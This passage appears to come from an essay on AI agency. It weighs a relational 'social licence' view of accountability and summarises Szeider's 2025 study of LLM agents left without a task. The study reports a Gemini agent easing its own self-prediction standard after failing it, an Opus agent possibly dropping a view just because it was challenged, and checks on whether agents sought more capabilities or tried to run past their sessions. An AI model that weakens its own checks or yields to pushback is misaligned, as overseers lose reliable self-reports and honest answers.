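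Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from grammar. In certain languages a speaker marks "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use such markers, in Samoan for example, to observe whom speakers treat as an agent and when. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. They favour the idea of a social licence, which changes the question to how an AI system comes to be treated as something that can be held accountable. They also see a motive behind talk of "increasing agency", since a company may find it convenient if people blame the agent for a harmful action instead of those who built and sold it.

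The relational view is better than its rivals at explaining whether a producer and a supervisor are one agent or two. Nothing in the harness determines this, and it's plausible that the answer depends on how people deal with them. When a company says that its AI reviewed and approved a decision, it is inviting others to treat the supervisor as a responsible party. Whether they should do so is a question about accountability and has little to do with the number of feedback rounds.

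The view is less convincing as a complete account. Whether a supervisor has permission to rewrite its tests depends on the software, not on what anyone thinks of the supervisor. Attribution can also be mistaken. A household that blamed its thermostat for the heating bill would not make the thermostat self-governing. Timaite and Castelle could reply that a licence comes from settled social practice, not from one family's habit. If so, a pair of models would be self-governing only if people accepted its authority over its own standards. In the loops examined so far, a developer or user can overrule the pair at any time.

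### Agents with nothing to do

All of these systems had a task. Removing the task is one way to look for goals of their own, and Szeider (2025) did this with six commercial models in September 2025 in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The agent's final response in each cycle became its input for the next, with no supervisor or outside standard. The agent could store notes in a permanent memory and message a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. It could not run programs or act on anything else.

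The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, in which the agent set itself a project and worked through it, ran experiments on its own behaviour, or developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
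| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent started from the behaviour of ant colonies and devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a "negative pheromone" to warn others off bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it went through the code step by step and listed four bugs. Nobody had asked for this work, which took up most of the run.

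A Gemini agent tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It expected to message the operator, but instead it read its stored description of itself. The agent decided that this was still consistent with its nature, and for the next trial it predicted only a broad category of action. After failing to meet its own standard, it had adopted an easier one. The loop had no task or outside check that could have counted against the change.

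These runs show that a model can produce and sustain an aim that no user gave it, and that different models produce different aims. They are much weaker evidence that the aims belong to the model in any deeper sense. The prompt described the agent as autonomous and "designed for continuous exploration", and told it to choose what to explore, which is close to giving it a task. The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator explained that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

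The consistency between runs is also less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the randomness of the models' sampling at or near its minimum, so three runs from the same prompt should tend to resemble one another. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and does not claim that the agents were self-aware. No agent asked for more capabilities, which is mildly informative because an agent could have asked the operator. The agents also never tried to continue past the end of their sessions, but this is hardly informative because their tools offered no way to do it.

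Szeider also had every model rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale, from no experience at all to something like full human consciousness. The ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9 for the same histories. If someone asked a supervisor model what these agents are, the answer would therefore depend mostly on which model they asked.

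The most useful episode for the question of self-government is a small one in which an operator challenged an Opus agent for connecting its own situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. The agent gave up the connection, remarked that it tended to prefer aesthetic links to rigorous ones, and turned to scientific theories instead. It may have seen that the objection was sound, or it may have yielded because someone objected, as models do when they abandon correct answers when asked whether they are sure. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the operator raise good objections in some runs and bad ones in others, then checking whether the agent gives up its project only for the good ones.
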